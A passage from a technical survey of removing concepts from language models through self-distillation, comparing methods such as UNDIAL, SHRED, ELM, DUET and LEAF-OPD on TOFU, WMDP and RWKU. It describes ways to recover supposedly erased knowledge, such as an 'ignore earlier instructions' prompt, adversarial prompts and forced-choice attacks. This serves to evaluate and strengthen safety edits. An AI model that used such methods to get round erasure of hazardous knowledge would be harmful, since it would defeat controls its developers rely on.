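| 3 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.19 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.11 | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

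Under gradient ascent, the push on "Hogwarts" grew from −0.30 to −1.00 over the same seven steps. Under self-distillation, it starts larger and shrinks to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. If the student's probability for "Hogwarts" fell below the teacher's 0.10, the push would turn positive and raise it again.

The three remaining entries keep their original proportions of 3 to 2 to 1, so the entry that was already most likely gains the most probability. The student will now most often write that Harry attends Eton, which is wrong but fluent.

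The second most likely token can also belong to the concept. Suppose the model gives "Ron" 0.55, "Hermione" 0.40 and everything else 0.05 after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", and the forget text continues with "Ron". Subtracting 3 from the logit for "Ron" produces a teacher that gives "Hermione" 84%. This problem led Eldan and Russinovich to reject gradient ascent, and a fixed teacher doesn't remove it. Only forget-set sentences in which "Hermione" comes next would lower the logit for "Hermione".

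UNDIAL also lowers the probability of every token in the forget text, including "the" and "for". Dong and colleagues tried a variant that computes the loss only on nouns and named entities, which a standard parser identifies. This variant gave a better trade-off between forgetting and text quality than the basic method, which is consistent with some of the damage coming from penalising grammatical words.

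### SHRED

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, look for a way to choose the positions without a parser. Their idea is that a passage's distinctive information sits in its least predictable tokens. Even a model that has memorised a passage tends to be surer of "of" and "the" than of a name or a date, so the ranking survives when all the probabilities are high. The method has four stages:

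1. Run the original model over the forget text and record its logits at every position. Skip the opening tokens of each example, where probabilities are low merely because there is little context.
2. Sort the remaining positions by the probability of the token that actually comes next. Mark the lowest fraction P as forget positions. The default is half.
3. Build the targets. At forget positions, remove the next token from the teacher's distribution by setting its logit to minus infinity. Elsewhere, leave the distribution alone. In both cases keep only the K most likely remaining tokens and rescale them to add up to one.
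4. Train the student, which starts from the original weights, to match the targets at all these positions.

At a forget position, the target probabilities in the running example become 0 for "Hogwarts", 0.50 for "Eton", 0.33 for "the" and 0.17 for the others. The push on the logit of "Hogwarts" is then minus the student's probability for it, so it starts at −0.70 and shrinks as that probability falls. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so the logit keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

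Hu and colleagues print a loss that differs from this arithmetic. It restricts the student's logits to the teacher's K tokens before comparing the two distributions. As written, it would teach the student nothing, because the removed token is not among the K and the untrained student gives the others the same relative probabilities as the teacher, so the divergence would start at zero. Their trained models did forget, so the code presumably includes the removed token in the student's probabilities.

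The untouched positions serve as a retain set. There, the student trains to match the original model's predictions, which protects grammar and common phrases. UNDIAL is close to the special case in which P is 100% and no positions are left untouched to preserve the original behavior.

However, predictability is only a rough guide to what belongs to the concept. In the earlier example, the model gave "Hermione" a 98% probability after "Harry's closest friends are Ron and". If that position falls in the more predictable half of its passage, SHRED leaves the teacher unchanged there and trains the student to keep predicting "Hermione". The same may happen with a name that recurs throughout a page, since later mentions are easier to predict than the first.

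Hu and colleagues offer a stronger variant for cases where paraphrases must also be removed. It removes the next token along with the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", it would remove both "Ron" and "Hermione", which solves the runner-up problem. After "packed his trunk for", it would remove "Hogwarts", "Eton" and "the". The target would then consist entirely of tokens that originally shared 5% of the probability, some of which might not make sense.

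An example from the SHRED paper shows where the probability goes in a real model. Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author in the TOFU dataset, was born on June 9, 1951. A model retrained without his data gave August 12, 1971, and the SHRED student gave March 25, 1951. Both answers are fluent and wrong, as intended. But the student got the year right, and a single example can't show whether that was chance or knowledge left over from the original training.

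Hu and colleagues acknowledge that SHRED can lower only tokens that occur in the forget text. This matters for erasing concepts because, if the forget documents never mention part of a hazardous subject, the selection step cannot select tokens for that part, even if a test covers it.

### Attention smoothing

Attention Smoothing Unlearning (ASU), the method that Zare Zade and colleagues propose, leaves the output logits alone and changes how the teacher reads the text. In a transformer, each attention head assigns weights to the tokens so far and passes on a weighted average of the information stored at them. ASU inserts a temperature τ into the softmax that produces these weights:

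softmax( QKᵀ / (τ·√d_k) ) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values that the head computes from the text, and d_k is the length of a key. A τ of 1 gives the original model, and a larger τ spreads the weights more evenly. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on "Harry", 10% on "trunk", 6% on "August" and 4% on a fourth token. At τ = 2.3, which Zare Zade and colleagues used for one of the TOFU tasks, the weights become about 50%, 20%, 16% and 14%. "Harry" still gets the most weight, but more of the signal now comes from the other tokens.

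The teacher should lose facts before it loses grammar. To test this, Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which tokens in TOFU answers state a fact, such as a name or birthplace, and which only hold the sentence together, such as "is" and "the". They fed each question and its answer to teachers with different temperatures and measured the loss, −log p, on each kind of token. The loss rose with τ for both, but far more steeply for the factual tokens.

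The researchers explain this by the context each kind of token depends on. To recall where an author was born, the model has to connect the question to that particular name, which takes sharp attention to a few earlier tokens. Almost any nearby context is enough to predict "in" after "was born", and function words are so frequent in training that small disturbances hardly affect them. The same gap appeared when the researchers smoothed only layers 6 to 8, where earlier work had located much of factual recall. A student trained on that teacher did nearly as well on TOFU as one trained on the fully smoothed teacher.

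Zare Zade and colleagues also argue formally that smoothing can remove facts while preserving fluency. They prove that raising τ shifts weight from tokens with above-average attention scores to those with below-average ones, which is true of any softmax. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions, including that moving from sharp to uniform attention cuts a factual token's lead over its rivals by at least a fixed amount, and that function tokens barely respond. These assumptions are close to the conclusion itself, so the measurements on TOFU are better evidence.

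The finding concerns facts in general, so a smoothed teacher should also become less sure that London is in England if a forget-set sentence mentions it. Nothing in the edit refers to the concept, so ASU relies on the choice of forget text to target the erasure and on a separate retain loss to protect everything else. As the temperature τ grows without limit, every head outputs a plain average of the preceding text and the teacher becomes incoherent. On one TOFU task, results were steady for temperatures between 2.0 and 2.8.

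### Erasure of Language Memory

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) does refer to the concept. Gandikota and colleagues treat the model as a classifier that can judge whether a piece of text shows knowledge of a subject. They write two short prefixes, one stating that the text comes from an expert on the subject, c₋, and one stating that it comes from a novice, c₊. The teacher multiplies each token's ordinary probability by a ratio:

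P_teacher(x_t) ∝ P(x_t) · [ P(x_t | c₊) / P(x_t | c₋) ]^η

All the probabilities are also conditional on the preceding text, and η sets the strength of the edit. By Bayes' rule, the model can also be used as a classifier. If a passage is much more probable after the expert prefix than after the novice one, the model's probabilities imply that an expert probably wrote it. Reducing the probability of tokens that are more likely after the expert prefix therefore produces text that the model would be less likely to classify as an expert's.

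Suppose the probabilities after the expert prefix are 0.90 for "Hogwarts", 0.04 for "Eton", 0.04 for "the" and 0.02 for all other tokens. After the novice prefix, they are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. The novice-to-expert ratio is 1/3 for "Hogwarts" and between 6 and 8 for the rest. With η = 1, "Hogwarts" falls to about 0.10 and "Eton" rises to 0.48, close to the UNDIAL target, but nobody had to specify which token to lower. If "Ron" and "Hermione" are both more likely after the expert prefix, ELM lowers both, whichever one appears in the forget text. ELM therefore depends on how well the model can imitate a novice, because there is no correction if "Hogwarts" is equally likely after both prefixes.

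The prefixes only help to compute the targets, and the student's input never includes them. A simpler teacher would be the model with an added instruction and no arithmetic on its probabilities.

Gandikota and colleagues add two more terms to the loss. A retain term trains the student to match the original model on other text. For a fluency term, they generate continuations of forget-set prompts from the edited distribution and train the student on them, so that it learns to write coherently after its first altered word. Larger models wrote fluently without this term. The researchers train only low-rank adapters on the early layers.

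### Divergence Decoding

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, take the correction from two small auxiliary models, one trained with the unwanted material and one without it. If z_with and z_without are their logits, the teacher's logits are

z_teacher = z_original + α · (z_without − z_with)

The small models do not need to write well, because only the difference between their predictions changes the large model's prediction. That difference estimates what the unwanted material contributed. If the small model trained without that material has a logit for "Hogwarts" that is 3 lower than the other small model's, and their other logits are the same, setting α to 1 reproduces UNDIAL's target exactly. At α = 1.5, near the best value in tests of this method, the probability of "Hogwarts" falls to about 0.03.

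The formula closely resembles the one in *Who's Harry Potter*, which used the reinforced model as the model with the material and the original model as the one without it, although the original had also been trained on the books. A small model that really lacks the material gives a cleaner comparison, but someone has to supply one. For TOFU, Merchant and Levy used a one-billion-parameter model trained without the forgotten authors, in effect a small oracle. Such a model is easy to make when the authors are invented. For Harry Potter, it would require filtering all material about the series out of a whole training corpus, though training a small model would at least be affordable.

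Running three models for every token is inconvenient, so Merchant and Levy also distil the combination into the original model, using only the forget set. The loss given in their paper is KL(student‖teacher), with both sets of logits divided by a temperature T. This reverses the usual order and penalises the student most for giving probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. The loss and its gradient are still zero when the two models agree. The distilled student recovered most of the benefit of running all three models. This is a borderline case of self-distillation because the edit comes from outside the original model, though the teacher is still mostly that model.

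| Method | How the teacher differs from the original model | Retain text in the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| *Who's Harry Potter* | Reads a translated text and has lower logits for tokens that further training on the books would raise | None |
| UNDIAL | Has a lower logit for the next token in the forget text | None |
| SHRED | Lacks the next token, or all the leading tokens, at the least predictable positions | None |
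| ASU | Has flatter attention | Yes |
| ELM | Weights each token by a novice-to-expert ratio | Yes |
| Distilled Divergence Decoding | Adds the difference between two small models | None, though the small models use it |

### Is a fixed target enough?

Dong and colleagues argue that self-distillation is stable because the student learns from a fixed teacher. UNDIAL's loss is lowest at a definite, ordinary distribution, such as one that gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.10, so the student settles there by itself. With gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), the developer has to stop training at the right moment. NPO's loss also has a lower bound, but training approaches it only as the probability of the forget text goes to zero.

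Experiments support the claim about stability. Dong and colleagues tracked how far each model's predictions on news articles were from those of reference models supplied by MUSE, the benchmark of news and books. Models trained with gradient ascent or NPO eventually collapsed, while those trained with UNDIAL levelled off at every learning rate and value of γ they tried. Hu and colleagues kept training a model with SHRED for tens of thousands of steps after it had converged on TOFU, and its score for general usefulness stayed within 0.02.

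Training can be stable even when the teacher is poor. Dong and colleagues also trained a small model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, to forget passages it had memorised. They scored its writing with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text and has a maximum of 1. The original model scored 0.718. With γ at 3, 10 and 30, the students scored 0.674, 0.450 and 0.437. Training at γ = 30 was as smooth as before, but the student wrote worse text. The scores at 10 and 30 are similar, perhaps because the teachers are too. In the four-token example, γ = 10 already lowers the probability of "Hogwarts" to 0.0001, so a larger value hardly changes the target.

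Gandikota and colleagues tested a worse teacher by replacing ELM's target distribution with a random one. Zephyr-7B still correctly answered 57.9% of the biosecurity questions in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, down from 64.4% before erasure. Its text on the erased subjects was incoherent. Maximum-entropy training also has a fixed but unusable target.

Even with a good teacher, training determines the student's behaviour only on the text in the training set. Many settings of the weights match the teacher on 5,000 forget passages but can behave very differently on other text. When Gandikota and colleagues removed ELM's retain term, the target on forget text was just as bounded, but the model's score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 58.5% to 23.6%, about what guessing would give.

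UNDIAL and SHRED don't need a retain set, unlike ELM, perhaps because they make smaller edits. UNDIAL's teacher differs from the original model in one logit at each position, and SHRED's default teacher matches the original at half the positions. ELM reweights the whole vocabulary, so the student has to change more and can more easily lose behavior that should be preserved. Nobody has tested this explanation by running all three methods on the same model and forget set without a retain term.

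A fixed target constrains only the student's outputs, but erasure is supposed to change what the model knows. UNDIAL's teacher is the original network with a subtraction at the very end, so it still contains everything it learned about Hogwarts. A student could match this teacher perfectly by keeping its earlier layers unchanged and learning when to suppress "Hogwarts" in the layers near the output. The loss would be no lower for a student that produced the same outputs after losing the knowledge. Since training starts from weights that already encode the concept, hiding it may take a smaller change than removing it.

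Merchant and Levy looked for signs of such a superficial fix. They computed the gradient of their distillation loss at each layer of the original model, without updating any weights. The gradient was present throughout the network and largest in the middle layers, where earlier research had found factual associations. They conclude that distillation does more than patch the final layers. But the measurement shows only where the first training step would change the model, and a large gradient in a layer may redirect a fact rather than delete it.

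A more direct test measures how easily the knowledge comes back. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their SHRED student on 40 of the 400 question-answer pairs it had been trained to forget. The average probability it gave to correct answers across the forget set rose by 0.15, much less than for the suppression methods they also tested. The same fine-tuning raised the probability by only 0.05 in an oracle model never trained on the forget set. The student was therefore recovering some knowledge that the 40 examples alone could not have taught it.

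## What if the teacher is the same model with an added instruction?

A written instruction is simpler than the teachers described so far, which needed altered logits, flatter attention or extra models. A developer can tell a model to answer as if it had never heard of Harry Potter, and the model will usually decline questions about Hogwarts or claim not to know. But the instruction works only while it is in the prompt, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the answers back.

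Context distillation trains the instructed behaviour into the weights. Only the teacher's input includes the instruction, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without it. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) credits the technique to a 2022 paper by Snell, Klein and Zhong. For concept erasure, it has the advantage of specifying a usable replacement for the erased text. A student trained with UNDIAL, which lowers one logit at a time, may write that Harry attends Eton, while a student trained to match an instructed teacher says it can't answer.

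### Fixed text and the student's own text

Distillation compares teacher and student at each position of some text, so the developer has to choose the text. Suppose the question is where Harry Potter goes to school, and the instructed teacher writes "I don't know which school that is." If all the training answers look like this, the student learns to continue a refusal but gets no training on continuing an answer that has already begun "Harry goes to".

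In on-policy training, the student first answers the question itself, without the instruction. The teacher then computes its probabilities at every position of the student's answer. If x is the question, c the instruction and y the student's answer of T tokens, the loss is

L = E [ (1/T) Σ KL( P_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ‖ P_student(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, the sum runs over all T positions, and E is an average over questions and over answers sampled from the student. Because the student's answers change as it trains, the training text always contains its current mistakes. Researchers call this on-policy self-distillation when the teacher and student are the same model and only the teacher's input has extra information. Pang and colleagues take the method from a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, where the extra information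 was the worked solution to each problem.

### DUET and the first token

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) avoids the choice of text by training only on the first token of the answer, before either model has written anything. To erase Harry Potter, it used 100 questions about the books, without answers, and 100 unrelated questions. The instruction tells the teacher to respond as if it had never known the series. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, refined the wording over several rounds.

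For each question, the teacher reads the instruction and the question and produces a logit for every possible first token of its answer. DUET selects the 1,000 tokens with the highest logits. The student reads only the question, and training moves its logits for those tokens towards the teacher's. The loss for each token grows with the square of the gap between the two logits when the gap is small, and in proportion to the gap when it is large, so a few extreme logits can't dominate. DUET trains on unrelated questions in the same way, with the teacher still reading the instruction, because the instruction shouldn't change the answers to them.

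The loss covers only the teacher's top 1,000 tokens, so if "Hogwarts" is not among them, no term lowers its logit directly. "Hogwarts" becomes less likely because the tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", become more likely.

On Llama-3.2-3B, self-distillation reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 40.0 to 6.0 on 500 Harry Potter questions, where 100 would be a perfect match. The instructed teacher scored 4.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals, with the same unrelated questions mixed in, reduced the score only to 37.8. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer signal from the teacher's logits.

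They also tried worse instructions. A teacher told to answer no questions produced a student that scored 25.6 on Harry Potter and lost much of its accuracy on unrelated questions. A teacher told only to shorten its answers produced a student that scored 27.6. That instruction has nothing to do with Harry Potter, yet it accounts for about a third of the full method's drop, so word overlap partly measures the style of an answer.

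### Why an instructed teacher goes along with the answer

LEAF-OPD, the method of Pang and colleagues, trains on whole answers written by the student, which exposes a problem that doesn't appear in the teacher's own answers. For example, one TOFU question asks where the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The teacher politely refuses to answer when it is told not to reveal private information. But during on-policy training, it has to assign probabilities to the student's answer, which begins "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in".

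The instruction makes a large difference at the first position, where the teacher gives a high probability to the opening of a refusal and a low one to "Basil". A few tokens later, a refusal would no longer fit the sentence. The teacher's most likely continuation of "was born in" is a place, probably the right one. By the time the student reaches "Kuwait City", the teacher's probabilities are almost the same with and without the instruction, so the loss trains the student to keep giving the fact at the position where it appears.

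Pang and colleagues measure this by taking answers from the original model and computing each token's probability twice with the same teacher:

Δ_t = log P(y_t | c, x, y_<t) − log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

A negative Δ_t means the instruction makes the token less likely. The Supervision Signal is the average of −Δ_t over a stretch of the answer. SS₁ covers the whole answer and SS₀.₅ its second half. A value of 1 means the instruction divides the probability of a typical token by about 2.7.

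Suppose an answer has eight tokens, and the instruction lowers the log-probability of the first by 8 and the second by 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. SS₁ is 9/8, or about 1.1, which looks adequate, but SS₀.₅ is zero. Pang and colleagues therefore accept a teacher only if both values, averaged over the forget set, exceed 1. They chose this threshold after comparing weak and strong teachers and do not derive it from theory.

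If a teacher fails, it is fine-tuned briefly to refuse more firmly when the instruction is present. This took 20 made-up questions about people who do not appear in the benchmark for TOFU, and 240 for RWKU, the benchmark of 200 famous people. For news articles, half of the forget examples also included up to 20 tokens of the true continuation, so the teacher learned to refuse even after the article's text had begun to appear. After this fine-tuning, both values rose on all three benchmarks.

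Both teacher and student then start from the repaired weights, which still contain the target knowledge. Without the instruction, the repaired model's answers about the TOFU authors overlap with the correct ones at 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. The student is therefore close to the original model when distillation starts.

In the second stage, the teacher stays fixed and the student writes one answer to each question. The student learns to match the teacher given the instruction on forget questions and the teacher without it on retain questions.

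### Forward and reverse KL

The loss above is a forward KL divergence, KL(teacher‖student). Pang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the reverse, KL(student‖teacher). The choice hardly matters with a repaired teacher but matters a great deal with an unrepaired one. The table shows how much the models' answers about two forgotten TOFU authors overlap with the correct answers. Before training, the overlap was 0.99 for Llama2-7B and 0.93 for Qwen3-8B.

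| Teacher | Divergence | Llama2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | Reverse | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Repaired | Forward | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Unrepaired | Reverse | 0.736 | 0.554 |
| Unrepaired | Forward | 0.039 | 0.003 |

The gradients offer a possible explanation. Let p be the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's. Under forward KL, a training step changes the token's logit in proportion to p − q, as in UNDIAL. Under reverse KL, the change is proportional to −q · [log(q/p) − KL(student‖teacher)]. The factor q makes this change tiny for any token to which the student currently gives a very low probability.

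Suppose the first token can only be "Basil" or "I'm". The student gives them probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Forward KL raises the logit of "I'm" in proportion to 0.90, and reverse KL raises it in proportion to 0.009, a hundred times less. If the teacher differs from the student only at the first token, reverse KL loses most of the signal. A repaired teacher differs at many positions, which gives either version of KL more signal.

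Forward KL does not fully make up for a weak teacher. On Qwen3-8B, it eliminated the correct answers, but the combined score for other knowledge fell from 0.63 to 0.54. With a repaired teacher, that score stayed at 0.63.

Pang and colleagues also tried training with an unrepaired teacher on the first token alone, much as DUET does, but it worked poorly. Overlap on Llama2-7B was still 0.45 with forward KL and 0.92 with reverse KL. Zhong and colleagues had found that one token worked better than complete answers. When they extended DUET to complete answers at the same learning rate, forgetting did not improve, and the score on MMLU, the general exam, fell by more than five points. However, the teacher generated those answers, so the later tokens only continued a refusal that had already begun and taught the student little. The two papers also use different models, losses and learning rates,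 so their results do not settle whether one token is enough.

### LEAF-OPD's results

In a test of forgetting two TOFU authors, LEAF-OPD reduced the overlap with correct answers about them to 0.0027 on both Llama2-7B and Qwen3-8B. A model retrained without those authors scores about 0.4 because its plausible guesses share many words with the correct answers, whereas LEAF-OPD's student almost always refuses to answer. The student's combined score for other knowledge rose from 0.62 to 0.69 on Llama2-7B and from 0.63 to 0.64 on Qwen3-8B. Overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell slightly on Llama2-7B (0.98 to 0.94) and considerably on Qwen3-8B (0.91 to 0.68).

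LEAF-OPD scored 0.014 on Llama2-7B and 0.097 on Qwen3-8B for forget quality, TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model. These were the best scores among the methods tested, but the score is a p-value, and 0.014 would ordinarily count as evidence that the two models differ. On Llama2-7B, the score fell to about 10⁻⁹ with ten authors to forget and about 10⁻¹⁷ with twenty, partly because the larger number of questions makes the test more sensitive. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reached 0.33 with ten authors but roughly halved the model's other knowledge. By TOFU's standard, LEAF-OPD's student behaves very differently from a model that never learned about the authors.

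For RWKU, Pang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write training questions about each famous person, since the benchmark has none. The scores below are the share of the correct answer that appears in Llama3-8B's response, so lower is better except in the last row.

| RWKU test | Original model | NPO | ReRULE | LEAF-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 85.6 | 46.6 | 26.5 | 13.1 |
| Direct questions | 70.3 | 39.0 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
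| Adversarial prompts | 74.7 | 35.3 | 33.2 | 29.2 |
| Average of the three | 76.9 | 40.3 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| Neighbouring facts (higher is better) | 87.6 | 75.1 | 74.1 | 77.1 |

ReRULE, the closest competitor, also trains the model to refuse, but uses reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises each answer as a whole. LEAF-OPD's average is 34% lower than ReRULE's. Its advantage is smallest on adversarial prompts, which recover about five times as much of the correct answer as direct questions do. The student may have learned to refuse familiar kinds of question while retaining some of the facts, which would explain this gap.

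### Separate instructions for forgetting and keeping

A refusal can also remove too much from an answer. If a model that reads images has to forget who someone is, it should still describe the person's coat. *CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 20% of the tokens in such answers depend strongly on the target.

CUSE gives the teacher one of two instructions. For people the model should forget, the instruction is not to disclose, confirm or reconstruct the sensitive information. For everyone else, it is to give accurate and informative answers without needless refusals or omissions. The student gets neither instruction and trains on its own answers, with forward KL in both cases.

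On forget examples, CUSE also gives more weight to the tokens that depend on the person's identity. It replaces the face in the picture and any identifying names in the question, then uses the original model to measure how much less likely each token of the answer becomes. Raw weights range from 1 for tokens that lose no probability to 3 for those that lose the most, and are then rescaled to average 1. In the four-token answer "Jasper wears a coat", only "Jasper" depends on the face, so the raw weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 become 2, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67.

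Ding and colleagues tested the method on invented people with photographs and biographies. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the people to forget fell from 59.2% to 11.2%, while accuracy on the retained people stayed near 60%. Accuracy on the people to forget fell only to 24.0% when all tokens had equal weight, and only to 57.0% when the student trained on fixed answers instead of its own. In this experiment, training on the student's own text mattered much more than the weighting.

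A written instruction may not be enough to make a good teacher when the input includes a photograph. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, tried three wordings of the instruction on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The strictest lowered the overlap with the correct answers only from 0.57 to 0.46. Combining an instruction with a disrupted image lowered it to 0.11. With the same base model, CUSE left the teacher's image intact, and its student still reached an overlap of 0.13. CUSE's wording or its on-policy training may explain this, but the two papers share no experiment that could show which.

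### Has the model forgotten, or learned to withhold?

The main objection to all these methods, which also applies to UNDIAL, is that the teacher still has all its knowledge, so a student can match it just by learning when to refuse. DUET seems especially vulnerable to this objection because its loss covers only the first token of the answer. A student could minimize that loss by beginning with "Unfortunately" while retaining every fact about Hogwarts.

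Pang and colleagues similarly question whether methods that only add an instruction to the prompt remove knowledge or just suppress it. They argue that LEAF-OPD puts the behaviour into the weights, so it no longer depends on a prompt. Zhong and colleagues make the same argument for DUET and support it with a test in which a prompt tells the model to ignore earlier instructions. This restored the teacher's answers but hardly affected the student's, which shows that the refusal has become part of the model but not that the knowledge is gone. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that surface refusal is hard to tell apart from real forgetting, and Pang and colleagues describe what the student learns as "withholding behavior".

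Multiple-choice results are hard to interpret, though they appear to answer the objection. DUET lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions to 29.4% for biology and 26.6% for cybersecurity, close to the 25% expected by chance. But WMDP's standard scoring compares the logits of the four answer letters at the first position of the answer, which is also where DUET trains the model to start a refusal. That training might disturb the scores without removing the knowledge. CUSE's 11.2% is well below chance, which could mean that the model refuses to choose or avoids an answer it can still identify.

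*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection by forcing the model to choose an option. Its method, FASD, trains refusal and forgetting separately. For refusal, the student learns on its own answers from a copy of the model that has been told the information is unavailable. To stop this teacher from completing a half-written name, FASD sets the probability of the name's next token to zero and rescales the rest. For forgetting, FASD applies NPO to the tokens of the correct answer that carry the fact. If the answer is "The person's name is Jasper Norwood", it penalises only "Jasper Norwood", whatever the student would have written. A third loss, on people the model should still know about, preserves other knowledge.

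They then removed one part at a time. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered 61.7% of the ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly before erasure. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each model acknowledged that it lacked the information, and the highest rating in the results was 5.

| Version | Ordinary multiple choice | Forced choice | Quality of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.0% | 15.8% | 4.42 |
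| Without the forgetting loss | 42.5% | 50.0% | 4.10 |
| Without the refusal loss | 53.3% | 58.3% | 1.09 |
| Without blocking the name | 16.7% | 21.7% | 4.50 |

The version without the forgetting loss is closest to LEAF-OPD and CUSE. It refused well, but when forced to choose an answer it was still right half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. In this model, at least, learning to refuse left much of the knowledge in place. Suppression alone, using NPO without the refusal loss, left even more knowledge accessible, and only the combination brought forced-choice accuracy below chance. Chen and colleagues call the two losses complementary, but the ablation doesn't show why they work so much better together.

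Since 15.8% is also below chance, Chen and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned to avoid the right answer. When they ranked the four options by the model's preference, the correct one came first in 15.8% of cases, second in 30.0%, third in 30.0% and last in 24.2%. An attacker who always chose the second or third option would be right 30% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. When they rotated the order of the options, average accuracy was 27.7%. For these questions, the results are much stronger evidence of lost knowledge than a refusal would be.

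The full method was weaker on the benchmark's held-out questions about the target information, which check whether forgetting extends beyond the training examples. It reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on these questions only from 60.8% to 40.0%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 49.2% to 7.5%, so how far forgetting extends seems to depend heavily on the model.

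## Which approach removes the target and spares its neighbours?

FASD's weak result on held-out questions is a failure of coverage, which is how far an erasure extends to paraphrases, other question formats and facts absent from the forget set. Precision also depends on specificity, which is how well closely related knowledge survives. Improving one can harm the other, because a change broad enough to affect unseen questions about Hogwarts may also affect questions about Eton.

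### Indirect and reversed questions

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures both removal of the target and preservation of its neighbours on four real topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster. It uses 25 facts about each topic and asks about each fact in three ways. A direct question names the topic, as in "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" A reverse question supplies the answer and asks for the topic. An indirect question replaces the name with a description such as "the disaster of January 1986". Every question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

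The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in two separate runs. One used data from an earlier benchmark, which tests only paraphrases of its training questions. The other used their own dataset, SUITE, which includes reverse questions. In both runs, they kept the indirect questions for testing. The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that each model still revealed.

| Method | Earlier data: direct | Earlier data: direct or indirect | Earlier data: reverse | SUITE: direct or indirect | SUITE: reverse |
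|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 12 | 0 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 68 | 96 |

With the earlier data, representation misdirection (RMU) seemed to have removed nearly all the target knowledge when questions were direct, but indirect questions showed that some remained. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) handled indirect questions better but failed on reverse ones. Training on SUITE fixed the reverse questions for NPO, as expected, since SUITE contains such questions, and it also helped with the indirect ones. RMU barely improved, possibly because it disrupts activations on text resembling its forget set, and a question that doesn't name the topic may not resemble that text enough.

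The methods differed in how much they damaged neighbouring knowledge. After training on the earlier data, gradient difference reduced accuracy on similar topics, such as the Columbia disaster, from 36% to 14%. It also reduced accuracy from 36% to 6% on questions that shared only their form with a forget question, such as "How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?" RMU left both kinds almost unchanged, at 38% and 34%. But no method preserved the closest facts, such as the year of the shuttle's first flight. The original model answered 44% of these correctly, compared with 0% to 16% for the treated models.

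SUITE's retain set includes such neighbours. Training on it raised gradient difference's average accuracy on retained questions from 24% to 45%, while the original model scored 51%. NPO's average stayed near 40%. Peleg and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters at least as much as the method. After training on SUITE with their own method, which trains the model towards a refusal, the model revealed none of the target facts and averaged 50.5% on retained questions.

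Rewording is a problem for answers as well as questions. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe a "squeezing effect" in which NPO moves probability from the exact forget-set wording to paraphrases with the same meaning. A model might stop writing "Hogwarts" and write "the school for wizards" instead. They attribute this to the softmax and say it applies to all methods that train on next-token predictions. But a teacher can influence where the lost probability goes. ELM's teacher lowers the probability of every continuation that is more likely from an expert than from a novice, which should include many of the paraphrases.

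### Producing an answer and recognising one

Suslik and colleagues tested suppression methods on 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. They wrote every question in both an open-ended and a four-option form. To test specificity, they asked about similar subjects, such as other famous fantasy novels when the target was Harry Potter. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for RMU and CRISP, which suppresses selected features. EMBER is an additional edit to the token embeddings.

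| Model and method | Multiple choice: target | Multiple choice: similar | Open-ended: target | Open-ended: similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it, original | 73.3 | 89.2 | 52.3 | 81.9 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 7.3 | 46.0 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 2.1 | 41.9 |
| RMU + EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 12.0 | 63.8 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 10.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, original | 84.4 | 92.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 |
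| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 4.2 | 44.9 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 4.8 | 43.4 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 8.1 | 56.4 |
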